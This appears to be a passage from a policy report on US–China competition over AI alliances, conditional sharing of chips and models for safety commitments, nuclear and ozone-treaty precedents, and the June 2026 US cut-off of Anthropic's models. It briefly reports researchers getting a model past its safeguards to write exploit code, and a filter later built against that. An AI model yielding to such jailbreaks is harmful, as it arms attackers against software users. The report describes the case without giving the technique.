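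The United States has a much better product to offer in AI than it had in 5G, at least in chips, so if countries had to choose, more of them might side with America than did during the Huawei campaign. The campaign is a better guide to open-weight models, where China again has a cheap product that many countries can use.

### Why G42 dropped its Chinese suppliers

G42 is the leading AI company in the UAE, and its chairman is the country's national security adviser. By 2023 it had Huawei equipment in its data centres and investments in Chinese technology companies. It also wanted Nvidia's best chips. That year the United States began requiring licences to export such chips to the UAE, so G42 could not build the systems it wanted without American approval.

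In December 2023 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that "we cannot work with both sides". G42 began removing Chinese hardware, and its investment fund said in early 2024 that it had sold its stakes in Chinese companies. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, under an agreement that included security assurances to the US and Emirati governments. The Carnegie Endowment reported that the Biden administration approved the deal. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, or the equivalent, to G42.

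The G42 case is the clearest success for the policy of making someone choose a side. The United States asked a single company to remove specific equipment and sell specific investments, and the company knew what it would get in return. American officials controlled the export licences, so they could withhold the reward if G42 did not comply.

The UAE itself had chosen differently when it faced a similar demand in 2021. Washington wanted guarantees about Huawei equipment before selling it 50 F-35 fighter jets. The Emirati government suspended the talks that December, citing technical requirements, limits on its sovereignty and a cost-benefit analysis, and Huawei stayed in its mobile networks. In June 2026 an Emirati official, Omran Sharaf, told Axios that his country still wanted "strategic autonomy" by working with trusted partners (*China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*, 2026).

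The different outcomes fit what each deal was worth to the UAE. AI is central to its plan for life after oil, and only the United States could license the chips. The UAE could buy fighter jets elsewhere, and in the same month it ordered 80 Rafales from France. Removing Huawei from one company's data centres was also far easier than removing it from the national phone network.

Like G42, Kazakhstan needs American chips for its data-centre plans. But Washington has not publicly asked it for anything as clear as removing certain equipment, or said which chips it would get for leaving WAICO.

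### Pressure on neutral states in the Cold War

In December 1955 the United States and Britain offered Egypt $70 million in grants towards a dam at Aswan, alongside a planned $200 million loan from the World Bank. Egypt had just bought arms from the Soviet bloc, and they made the offer partly to keep it from moving closer to Moscow. In May 1956 Gamal Abdel Nasser's government recognised Communist China. The American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, said in June that neutrality was, with rare exceptions, "an immoral and shortsighted conception". He withdrew the American offer on 19 July.

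Dulles acted partly because Congress disliked the project and he doubted that Egypt could afford it after buying so many weapons. But he also wanted to show neutral governments that they could not play one side off against the other.

A week later Nasser nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal, saying its revenue would pay for the dam. Britain, France and Israel invaded Egypt that autumn, and American pressure forced them to withdraw. The Soviet Union agreed in 1958 to finance the dam's first stage. Dulles had taken away something Egypt badly wanted and a rival was willing to supply, so Moscow gained more influence in Cairo. But the arms deal came before his decision, and Nasser went on jailing Egyptian communists, so Dulles did not simply drive Egypt into the Soviet camp.

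After India's monsoon failed in 1965, President Lyndon Johnson put pressure on the country by releasing shipments of American wheat only a month or two at a time. He wanted India to reform its farming, and he resented its criticism of the war in Vietnam. India did invest more in agriculture, which many of its own officials already wanted to do. But it kept criticising the war, and in 1971 it signed a friendship treaty with the Soviet Union.

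West Germany had more success with a rule much like the American one. Under the Hallstein Doctrine of 1955, it threatened to break off relations with any state, apart from the Soviet Union, that recognised East Germany. It carried out the threat against Yugoslavia in 1957 and Cuba in 1963. For over a decade, hardly any government outside the communist bloc recognised East Germany.

The rule was narrow and easy to obey. A neutral government could trade with East Germany and host its trade missions as long as it did not grant full recognition. East Germany could not match West German aid, and everyone knew what would trigger the penalty.

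But the doctrine also let neutral states press for more West German aid by hinting that they might recognise East Germany. Enforcing it also came to damage West Germany's own diplomatic relations. When Egypt received the East German leader Walter Ulbricht in 1965, West Germany cut aid to Egypt and established relations with Israel, and ten Arab states broke off relations with West Germany in response. Several governments recognised East Germany in 1969, and West Germany dropped the policy soon afterwards.

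A ban on joining WAICO might work similarly if it were as clear and easy to obey. The October statement is vaguer. It covers initiatives that serve a "competing vision" but doesn't list them, so a government cannot tell whether it may send officials to Chinese training courses or buy a Chinese cloud service.

### Does aid buy votes at the United Nations?

Researchers have compared American aid with votes at the UN to test whether money changes what governments do. In *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker (2006) found that a developing country's American aid rises by 59% on average while it holds one of the council's rotating seats, and falls back when it leaves. The increase is largest in years when the council matters most. Because the seats rotate mostly for reasons unrelated to aid, this is good evidence that Washington pays for influence,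 though it does not show that the payments changed any votes.

In *Does US Aid Buy UN General Assembly Votes?*, Axel Dreher, Peter Nunnenkamp and Rainer Thiele (2008) used data on 143 countries from 1973 to 2002 and found that countries that received more American aid voted with the United States more often. Grants and general support for a government's budget had the clearest effect, probably because leaders can spend that money as they like.

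The United States may give more aid to governments that already agree with it, which would produce the same pattern even if aid changed nobody's mind. The study uses statistical methods to separate this from any influence of aid, but these methods depend on assumptions that are hard to check.

Open threats have a worse record. In December 2017 President Trump threatened to cut aid to countries that voted for a General Assembly resolution against his recognition of Jerusalem as Israel's capital. The resolution passed by 128 votes to 9, with 35 abstentions and 21 countries absent. The threat may have produced some of the abstentions, but Egypt and Jordan, two of the largest recipients of American aid, voted for the resolution, and the United States kept funding both.

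A General Assembly vote is also a small thing to ask for. It usually does a government little harm and binds it to nothing, while giving up Chinese technology could affect its economy for years. If aid has only a modest effect on votes, the United States should expect to spend much more to get exclusivity.

### When does hedging pay?

An example with invented numbers shows when a government would ignore a threat of expulsion. Suppose American technology and investment are worth 10 to a country and Chinese technology and investment are worth 6. Having both is worth 13 rather than 16 because they partly overlap. There is also a 20% risk that the United States will withdraw the country's access for reasons unrelated to China.

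If the country chooses America alone, it has an 80% chance of getting 10 and a 20% chance of getting nothing. The expected value is 8, which is better than the 6 it would get from choosing China alone.

If a country hedges and the United States does not expel it, it has an 80% chance of keeping the benefits from both powers, worth 13, and a 20% chance of keeping only China's, worth 6. The expected value is 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 6 = 11.6. If the United States expels it for hedging, it gets 6.

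If the chance of expulsion is *p*, hedging is worth 11.6 − 5.6*p*. That is more than 8 as long as *p* is below 3.6 ÷ 5.6, or about 64%, so a government that thinks the chance is 50% should still hedge. With no risk of withdrawal, choosing America is worth 10 and hedging is worth 13 − 7*p*, so the threshold falls to 3 ÷ 7, or about 43%.

The threshold also moves if either side's offer becomes more or less valuable. The last two rows below are still based on a 20% risk of withdrawal and the assumption that Chinese access adds half its value to a country that already has American access.

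| | Choosing America | Hedging, not expelled | Hedging, expelled | Hedging pays if expulsion is less likely than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 8 | 11.6 | 6 | 64% |
| No risk of withdrawal | 10 | 13 | 6 | 43% |
| American access worth 14 | 11.2 | 14.8 | 6 | 41% |
| Chinese access worth 2 | 8 | 9.2 | 2 | 17% |

In this example, making American access more reliable discourages hedging about as much as making it 40% more valuable. Reducing the value of the Chinese offer does far more, which fits the British decision on Huawei. That is hard to repeat with AI models because the United States cannot stop Chinese companies from publishing them, though export controls on chips can slow the development of later versions.

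Unpredictable American behaviour makes hedging more attractive. If the risk of withdrawal rises to 40%, choosing America is worth 6, the same as being expelled. Hedging is then at least as good as choosing America, even if it is certain to lead to expulsion. Sudden restrictions such as the June cut-off of Anthropic's models therefore make any later threat of expulsion less effective.

Kazakhstan's experience so far has probably led other governments to think expulsion is unlikely. Expelling Kazakhstan would make the threat more believable to Singapore, but Pax Silica would lose a mineral supplier.

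A country that chooses America can still download Chinese open-weight models, which the example leaves out. The Saudi company Humain built a platform on one in September 2026, AsiaOne reports, and Saudi Arabia has a deal with Nvidia for advanced chips. Access to Chinese models makes it easier for a government to meet the American condition and stay out of WAICO, but it also means that Washington gains less when a government does so.

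## What could be offered in exchange for cooperation on AI risk?

Conditional benefit sharing means giving a state technology, access or money if it accepts safety or security rules. The rules concern what the state does with AI, so it could accept them and stay in WAICO. Neither bloc offers this today. American officials do attach security terms to some chip sales, as they did with G42 in the UAE, but mainly to keep the technology from China.

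### How the exchange works

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) divides the possible benefits into AI resources, access to AI systems and a share of the proceeds. Resources include compute, data and skilled people. A supplier can provide compute by shipping chips or by lending time on machines it keeps at home. Access to an AI system can mean an account with an online model or a copy of the model's parameters.

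Proceeds can be offered as grants or as a share of AI companies' profits. Under a 2020 proposal called the Windfall Clause, companies would promise in advance to give away part of any profits above an extreme level, such as 1% of the world's economic output. That threshold is more than $1 trillion a year, several times the largest annual profit any company has ever made, so the clause could not pay for a bargain today.

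Some benefits are easier to withdraw than others. A supplier can close an online account or hold back next year's chips, but it cannot take back an engineer's training, a spent grant or a downloaded model. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, warns that a state might break an agreement and "still walk away with shared assets". Suppliers will therefore prefer benefits they can withdraw. Recipients have reason to dislike those benefits, especially since the June cut-off of Anthropic's models.

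In return, the supplier can ask for four main things:

- chip security, which means guarding the data centre, keeping a register of its chips and letting inspectors count them
- testing of powerful models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, before anyone releases them
- prompt reports of serious accidents, break-ins and near misses
- no re-export, which covers chips and can also cover renting compute to customers the supplier has excluded

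The testing rule puts little burden on most states now because they build no frontier models. It becomes important if a foreign company wants to train one on their territory.

O'Keefe describes three ways to check compliance. An international body can send inspectors, member states can assess one another, and powerful members can use their own intelligence services. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, relies on mutual assessment and publishes a list of countries with weak controls. Pakistan was on that list from 2018 to 2022 and passed a series of laws to get off it. The task force is not based on a treaty, but banks treat listed countries with more suspicion.

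The penalty in O'Keefe's scheme is expulsion, which would cut a state off from frontier hardware and software. Governments are unlikely to believe that anyone would impose such a heavy penalty for a late report or a few missing chips. Smaller penalties, such as delaying the next shipment, are easier to carry out.

### Proposals since 2023

In August 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed certifying whole jurisdictions. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) explains that an International Artificial Intelligence Organization would certify states that comply with international standards and restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. Companies in a state with lax rules would therefore lose customers abroad, and the organisation would not have to license every company itself. No such organisation exists. The European Union's AI Act is narrower and sets rules for models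 sold in the EU, wherever their developers are based.

In July 2024, O'Keefe proposed "Chips for Peace", an agreement whose members would regulate their own frontier AI to prevent catastrophes, share the benefits, and use tools such as export controls to stop outsiders from undercutting them. The benefits would compensate states for accepting the rules. States could choose from cheap model access, help in adapting models, reserved compute, training and cash. Recipients would help design the whole agreement from the start. O'Keefe left open whether non-democracies could join.

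The US chip-export framework that lasted from January to May 2025 had some of these features. It let data-centre operators in many countries import more chips if they met security and reporting requirements. Many of the allies O'Keefe had in mind have since joined Pax Silica, which has no safety rules. At the UN Security Council in September 2026, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios repeated Washington's objection to global AI governance, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

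Researchers have kept refining the idea. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", which would bar states without a certified regulatory system from importing advanced chips. In December 2025, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues warned in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* that AI's current path could exclude billions of people from its benefits, and proposed a framework meant to balance access with safety. Governments have not adopted either plan.

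By November 2026, buyers were proposing conditions of their own. At an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, Mia Mottley was asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. She said it had to be "a condition of the sale". President Emmanuel Macron of France said companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security to get access to markets, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). By then 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call. Macron's condition would carry more weight than Mottley's, because the EU has about 450 million people and Barbados fewer than 300,000.

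### The proposed UN fund

In September 2024 a UN advisory body recommended a global fund "to put a floor under the AI divide". Governments then asked Secretary-General António Guterres for ways to pay for it. His report, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), suggests starting with $1 billion to $3 billion in voluntary contributions. It sorts countries into five tiers by AI capacity. The fund would start with the lowest tiers, where most governments have no AI strategy and private investors see little prospect of a return. Over two to four years, it would help a group of these countries reach a basic level of skills, data, models and compute.

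Each country's share would be small if many countries split the money. The report counts 92 especially vulnerable states, namely the least developed countries, landlocked developing countries and small islands. If they split $3 billion evenly, each would get about $33 million, the price of roughly 960 Nvidia H100 chips in 2022. That would easily cover a national training centre and a modest computing cluster.

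Governments and philanthropies would provide most of the money. The report also suggests that technology platforms voluntarily give 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of certain transactions, which would raise $100 million to $500 million for every $1 trillion of those transactions. Donors could issue bonds against their future pledges, as they have done for vaccines, or cancel some of a country's debt if it spends the savings on AI.

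The fund has had many supporters but was still only a proposal in late November 2026. UN News (2026) reported that Guterres set a target of $3 billion in New Delhi in February and called it less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue, which is true of the very largest companies. The *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance July 2026* (2026), from the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, asked governments to set up the fund, and DR Congo backed the fund in September. But Guterres, its main champion, leaves office at the end of December, and the American position on global governance makes a large US contribution unlikely.

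As designed, the fund might release money as countries met targets, as the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria does, but the targets would concern AI capacity rather than safety. Donors could add a safety target that recipients already want to meet, such as setting up an office that can test models. At Bridgetown, Guterres said the summit could strengthen every country's ability to test whether AI works safely in local contexts. A UN scientific panel had just reported that models perform worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. Testers in Kinshasa or Bridgetown would protect their own citizens and find faults that developers in California had missed.

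Participants in Bridgetown also proposed regional pools of graphics processors, the chips most used for AI, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). A pool would give small states a basic level of compute without each needing its own data centre, and inspectors would have fewer sites to visit.

### What happened when countries shared nuclear technology

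President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an exchange of this kind in his "Atoms for Peace" speech at the United Nations on 8 December 1953. The United States would help other countries to use nuclear energy if they kept it peaceful. It signed cooperation agreements with some 40 countries over the rest of the decade. It also supplied research reactors to Iran, Pakistan and what is now DR Congo. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to promote nuclear energy and check that states did not divert it to weapons.

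The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 extended the exchange to all its members. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted IAEA inspections. In return, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits the parties to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. The five recognised nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament.

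The IAEA's technical cooperation programme provides part of what Article IV promised. It has helped countries treat cancer with radiation, manage groundwater and control pests, and in the 1990s it helped Zanzibar wipe out the tsetse fly by releasing sterilised males. In the early 2020s, the programme's main fund had a target of roughly €90 million a year for about 150 countries and territories. States must pay for inspections through their regular dues, but contributions to this fund are voluntary, and developing countries have long complained about the difference. O'Keefe notes that some people in the Global South feel such programmes fell short of their aims.

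India's first nuclear test shows the risk of supplying technology in exchange for a promise about how it will be used. In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, later called CIRUS, and the United States agreed to supply heavy water for it. India promised to use both for peaceful purposes, but the agreements did not provide for international inspections. In 1971 Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, warned India that Canada would reconsider its cooperation if India used Canadian supplies for an explosion. India tested a device with plutonium from CIRUS on 18 May 1974 and called it a "peaceful nuclear explosion".

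Canada suspended its nuclear help within days, and the main exporting countries set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten their rules. But India already had the reactor and ran it until 2010, apart from a long break for repairs. In 2008, under American pressure, the Suppliers Group let its members sell civilian nuclear technology to India again, although India had still not joined the treaty.

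Political scientists disagree about how often civilian nuclear aid has led to weapons. Matthew Fuhrmann (2009) studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and found that countries that received such help were more likely to start weapons programmes, particularly if they faced military threats. Matthew Kroenig (2009) found that the danger came from "sensitive" help, such as bomb designs, weapons-grade material or plants for making it, and that ordinary civilian help had no clear effect. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow (2014) examined the IAEA's aid programme and found that states receiving aid related to the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue weapons.

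Nicholas Miller (2017) found that countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or obtain nuclear weapons. Such programmes give a country more technical ability, but they also attract foreign scrutiny, and a country that depends on imported fuel and reactors has more to lose from sanctions.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers counted different things. Most are compatible with the view that help close to weapons-making is dangerous, while power stations that depend on foreign suppliers may restrain a state. But the studies share the weakness that a desire for weapons may explain both the aid and the weapons programme, since a government that already wants a bomb has a reason to ask for civilian help.

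### How the ozone treaty won over China and India

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Rich countries had used most of these chemicals. China and India, which used little but expected to make many more refrigerators, stayed out at first. Building those refrigerators with CFCs could have undone much of what other countries achieved.

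The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of ozone-depleting chemicals per person a ten-year grace period. Members also had to ban imports of the chemicals from non-members from 1990, and later banned exports to them and imports of some products that contained the chemicals. Each new member shrank the market open to non-members, which made staying out more costly. South Korea, which exported cars and electrical goods, joined in 1992.

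A non-member could avoid these trade limits by showing that it followed the treaty's rules, so the penalty depended more on a country's conduct than on its membership.

The grace period and trade limits did not satisfy China or India, which wanted help with the cost of switching to other chemicals. In London in June 1990, governments agreed on a fund of $160 million for the first three years, with up to $80 million more, meant for China and India, if more developing countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and the fund's budget for the period reached $240 million.

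The American government opposed new money until shortly before the London meeting, then accepted a fund that paid only the agreed extra costs of switching. Rich and developing countries have seven seats each on its executive committee, so the donors cannot decide alone. Every UN member had joined the treaty by 2009, and countries have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it originally controlled.

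When countries broke the rules, other members usually combined help with pressure. Russia admitted in 1995 that it would miss its deadline for phasing out CFCs. The other members tied international funding to a new timetable and limited Russia's exports of the chemicals. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, were rising again. Measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan helped them trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions soon fell.

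### What carries over to AI

Like nuclear material, AI chips are physical goods that only a few companies can make, so suppliers can count and withhold them. But a reactor can make plutonium for 50 years, while a data centre falls behind within a few years if its owner cannot buy new chips. Suppliers of AI chips may therefore have more lasting influence than Canada had over India after providing a reactor.

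The CIRUS reactor could make only a few kilograms of plutonium a year, whereas someone who steals a model's parameters can make any number of copies at almost no cost. Letting a country use a model online is therefore much safer than giving it the parameters. O'Keefe also points out that AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium does, so restricting them would affect many more people.

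India's test shows that the terms need precise definitions. India could dispute what "peaceful" meant, and a government could likewise dispute what "safe" or "trustworthy" AI means. A missing serial number or an unreported training run is much harder to dispute.

The ozone fund is a good model for voting and for paying agreed costs. The treaty's trade limits would be harder to copy. They worked because CFC users soon had other chemicals, so they could give up CFCs without giving up refrigerators. Nobody has an equally capable substitute for frontier AI that is known to be safe, so a country that accepted a limit on it might lose some of its benefits. Scientists can also detect a country's CFC emissions by measuring the air outside its borders, but they cannot detect an AI training run that way, so an AI agreement would need inspectors or monitoring equipment inside data centres.

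The sums in AI are also much larger. A few hundred million dollars changed the calculations of the world's two most populous countries, while forecasts for a single economic zone in the Philippines are as high as $70 billion.

### A bargain for a country that hosts a data centre

An imaginary middle-income state belongs to both Pax Silica and WAICO and wants a large data centre. It has cheap power and some good engineers, but no frontier developer. It could sign a four-year agreement with the American government and a cloud company. The numbers below are also invented.

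| Subject | What the suppliers provide | What the host does |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 20,000 advanced chips in four yearly batches, owned by the cloud company | Keeps a register of serial numbers, reports losses within three days and allows no re-export |
| Local use | A tenth of the compute, at cost, for universities, hospitals and ministries | Provides land, and power at the normal industrial price |
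| Models | Early access to frontier models for the host's cyber defence agency | Protects the accounts and does not share them |
| Testing | Training and three years' pay for 50 testers | Forbids the release of any frontier model trained at the site until it passes agreed tests |
| Customers | A list of barred customers, with reasons | Identifies all large customers and reports very large training runs |
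| Incidents | Warnings of dangerous faults found elsewhere | Reports serious accidents and break-ins within three days |

At the H100's 2022 price, the chips would cost $680 million. The cloud company would pay for them and earn the money back from customers. The host would gain tax revenue, jobs and the equivalent of 2,000 chips for its own institutions. That would partly answer Malaysia's complaint about how little host countries gain.

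The agreement would not mention WAICO. The host could send officials to Chinese training courses and run Chinese open models on its share of the compute. Washington would have to accept in writing that neither activity would breach the agreement, which would mean an exception to the exclusivity policy it announced in October.

Three inspectors would visit every three months, one from the host, one from the United States and one from a third country that both accept. If the United States and China later agreed to limit frontier training, Beijing would also need access to the results and a say in choosing the third inspector. The host might worry about foreign monitoring equipment, so it could examine the meters before they were used. Bucknall and colleagues describe a precedent in the Open Skies Treaty, which let a country examine a foreign surveillance aircraft before it flew overhead to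 make sure it carried only the agreed sensors. The United States and the Soviet Union also jointly developed methods for checking nuclear tests during the Cold War.

How often inspectors should visit depends on how fast someone could train a dangerous model. California's frontier AI law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. One H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the format commonly used for training, and might average 40% of that. At that rate, all 20,000 chips together would need about 145 days to reach the threshold, so inspectors who came every three months would catch such a run before it finished. Newer chips are several times as fast, though, so the site would also need meters that record large jobs between visits. A customer could still split a run among several countries, and hosts would have to compare records to notice.

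Penalties would rise with the seriousness of the breach. The host would have 60 days to correct a faulty register. If chips disappeared, the suppliers would delay the next batch until the host explained what had happened. If a panel of arbitrators found that officials had deliberately diverted chips, the suppliers would end deliveries and early access to models. The host could take complaints about the suppliers to the same panel.

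Yearly batches also make cheating less attractive. Suppose a four-year agreement is worth 8 a year to the host, and a smuggler offers officials 15 in bribes and payments for chips. At the start, the host would lose 32 if it were caught, so cheating would be worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught were below 15 ÷ 32, or about 47%. In the last year only 8 is left to lose, so cheating would be worthwhile even if the host were certain to be caught. The suppliers should therefore offer to renew the agreement well before it ends. Corrupt officials may also keep the 15 while their country bears the loss, which is a reason to punish individuals as well as delay chip deliveries.

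### Could sharing spread dangerous capabilities?

Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing could put dangerous systems in more hands and make competition in AI less safe. Bucknall and colleagues add that joint research can let someone hide a backdoor in shared equipment.

The danger depends on what the suppliers share. In Kroenig's nuclear study, the harmful help was closely related to making weapons. The nearest equivalents in AI are a frontier model's parameters and training methods, and the bargain above includes neither. Hospital software, electricity and training for inspectors carry much less risk.

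The host could still seize the data centre, and 20,000 advanced chips would be enough to train a powerful model. A host that did this would lose repairs, new chips and probably most of its foreign customers. That might deter a government that wanted to keep selling computing power, but not one at war. More data centres would also give thieves more places to steal a model from. These risks are good reasons to choose hosts carefully and keep the most dangerous models off their sites, but weaker reasons to refuse every bargain, since companies are already building large data centres abroad with no safety terms.

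### Are the conditions a new kind of colonialism?

In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) point out that countries develop, use and govern AI within existing inequalities, and that US–China rivalry shapes who benefits. Dennis and colleagues warn that a powerful state could use shared benefits to coerce a weaker one. A government that has built its hospitals' software on American models will find it hard to refuse later American demands, even those unrelated to safety.

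Critics can point to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a strong precedent. It let five countries keep their nuclear weapons while the other members gave up the option, and in 1998 the Indian politician Jaswant Singh called the result "nuclear apartheid". Countries that exported nuclear technology also tightened their terms after 1974 without giving most of their customers a vote. Pakistan expressed a similar fear in September when it warned that pacing AI could become "gatekeeping".

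A safety bargain is easier to defend if the suppliers follow the same rules. An American company that must test its models before releasing them in the host country should also have to test them at home. The ozone fund's equal seats gave recipients real power over the money, and O'Keefe would let recipients lead in defining the benefits. Mottley's kill switch would give the customer a right to stop the service as well.

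The objection is strongest against the bargain Washington is most likely to offer now, which would have no international oversight and terms Washington could change when it likes. A fair agreement would limit the conditions to those in the text, so that Washington could not delay chip shipments because a country voted a certain way at the United Nations or signed a contract with Huawei's phone division.

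### Why accept conditions when Chinese models are free?

O'Keefe wrote in 2024 that Chips for Peace might have to compete with Chinese technological aid that came with fewer rules. That competition is stronger now that Chinese open-weight models are close to the best closed ones. A health ministry that needs a chatbot can use one of these models, so it has little reason to accept inspections in return for an American one.

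The bargain should therefore offer what a country cannot download. Chips are the clearest example, and free Chinese models make American chips more useful to a host country because it could run the models on them. Early access to frontier models is valuable to a cyber defence agency because open models are further behind in cyber defence than in other areas. Governments also want skilled people. The chairs of the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July, concluded that countries need to build capacity, "not access alone", according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

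The American advantage in chips may shrink. If Chinese companies start exporting large numbers of good AI chips with no safety terms, a host that disliked inspections could buy from them instead. The ozone treaty's trade limits worked because the main producers had joined it, and a chip agreement would eventually need China for the same reason. China has some interest in joining, since terrorists could use an unsafe model against it too, but it would not accept terms written to preserve an American lead.

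A strict bargain is hardly worth negotiating with the poorest states. They have no large data centres to inspect, and free models already meet many of their needs. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting at once with low-risk help, such as basic digital infrastructure and AI applications for development. Donors could provide this help without safety conditions and pay separately for what they want from these countries, such as incident reports and local tests. The help could go through a UN-linked network for AI training and capacity-building. By February 2026, 14 countries had nominated institutions for the network, including China, India, Kazakhstan and Kenya, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity*.

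## Can these states rely on American or Chinese promises?

A government that accepts inspections in return for chips or model access needs to know that the supplier will keep delivering. It has reason to doubt both the United States and China. The United States cut off foreign users from two leading models for 18 days in June 2026, and China has restricted exports of minerals that factories elsewhere could not quickly replace.

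### The June 2026 restrictions

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations. About 50 partners in its Project Glasswing programme used a version called Mythos Preview to search their own code and found more than 10,000 serious flaws. On 2 June the company extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, in over 15 countries, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The countries included India, Japan, South Korea, France and Germany, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic brings its most powerful Mythos AI model to India*.

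A week later Anthropic released two newer models built on the same underlying system. Mythos 5 went to a few Glasswing partners for cyber defence, and Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, went on general sale.

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to immediately stop all foreign nationals from using either model, whether they were abroad or in the United States. The ban covered even the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it turned off both models for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that its other models stayed online. Those presumably included the Mythos Preview that foreign institutions had just received.

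Officials cited national security in their letter but gave no details. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, reported that the officials feared someone could "jailbreak" the models, or get round their safeguards. Anthropic's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

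Anthropic found that weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the same flaws. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing the problem down, but if its tests were right, the ban denied foreign attackers little that they could not get elsewhere. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) suggests that Washington may have wanted to block Fable for everyone and used export controls to do so.

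On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", which were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, and the company promised officials earlier access to future models. Glasswing's foreign partners were still waiting for Mythos 5.

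While Anthropic was negotiating, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners that the government had approved. It was the first time Washington had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). About 20 companies got the preview. The request was meant to keep out most Americans as well as foreigners, whereas the order to Anthropic was aimed only at foreigners. OpenAI objected in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* to making such a process the long-term default. The limits ended in early July, when a White House official denied that OpenAI had needed permission, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported.

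### How partner governments reacted

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said nobody had done anything wrong, but that Canada would be doing something wrong if it failed to diversify. "It is never a good idea to have one option," he said (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). A European Commission spokesperson said emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz.

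The leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, met in France that week. They discussed an exemption that would let "trusted partners" use the American models, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). The diplomats who described the idea had not settled whether the partners would be countries or companies.

The cut-off did little economic harm. AI Frontiers points out that GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Fable 5 and stayed available, and that European governments had not yet built much on American models. Cyber defence was the main exception. A longer cut-off, or one that came once hospitals and tax offices depended on the models, would have done far more harm.

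Washington has kept control over early access to frontier AI. In July it began approving the companies on Anthropic's and OpenAI's partner lists, according to CNBC sources cited in Constantin (2026), *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. The White House called participation voluntary. The Information reported in *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* that companies could not tell how officials decided who qualified.

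In September the White House asked both developers not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them. One official said this was "because they're American companies", according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the British testers, who had helped to test Fable 5 before its release. The administration reversed the request within weeks, according to a Telegraph story summarised in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

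The British case matters more for safety than the brief loss of a commercial product, because Britain's institute looks for dangerous faults. Britain is one of America's closest intelligence partners and was among the first to sign the *Pax Silica Declaration*. If Washington can interrupt the institute's access, a new testing office in Kenya or Indonesia can hardly expect better treatment.

### The American record on chips and aid

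In April 2025 the United States began requiring a licence to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export limits. It reversed the decision that July. American rules also changed for allies. A chip-export framework from early 2025 put western Europe in its most trusted tier and much of eastern Europe in a lower one. The lower tier included Poland, a NATO member that buys many American weapons. The Trump administration scrapped the framework within months.

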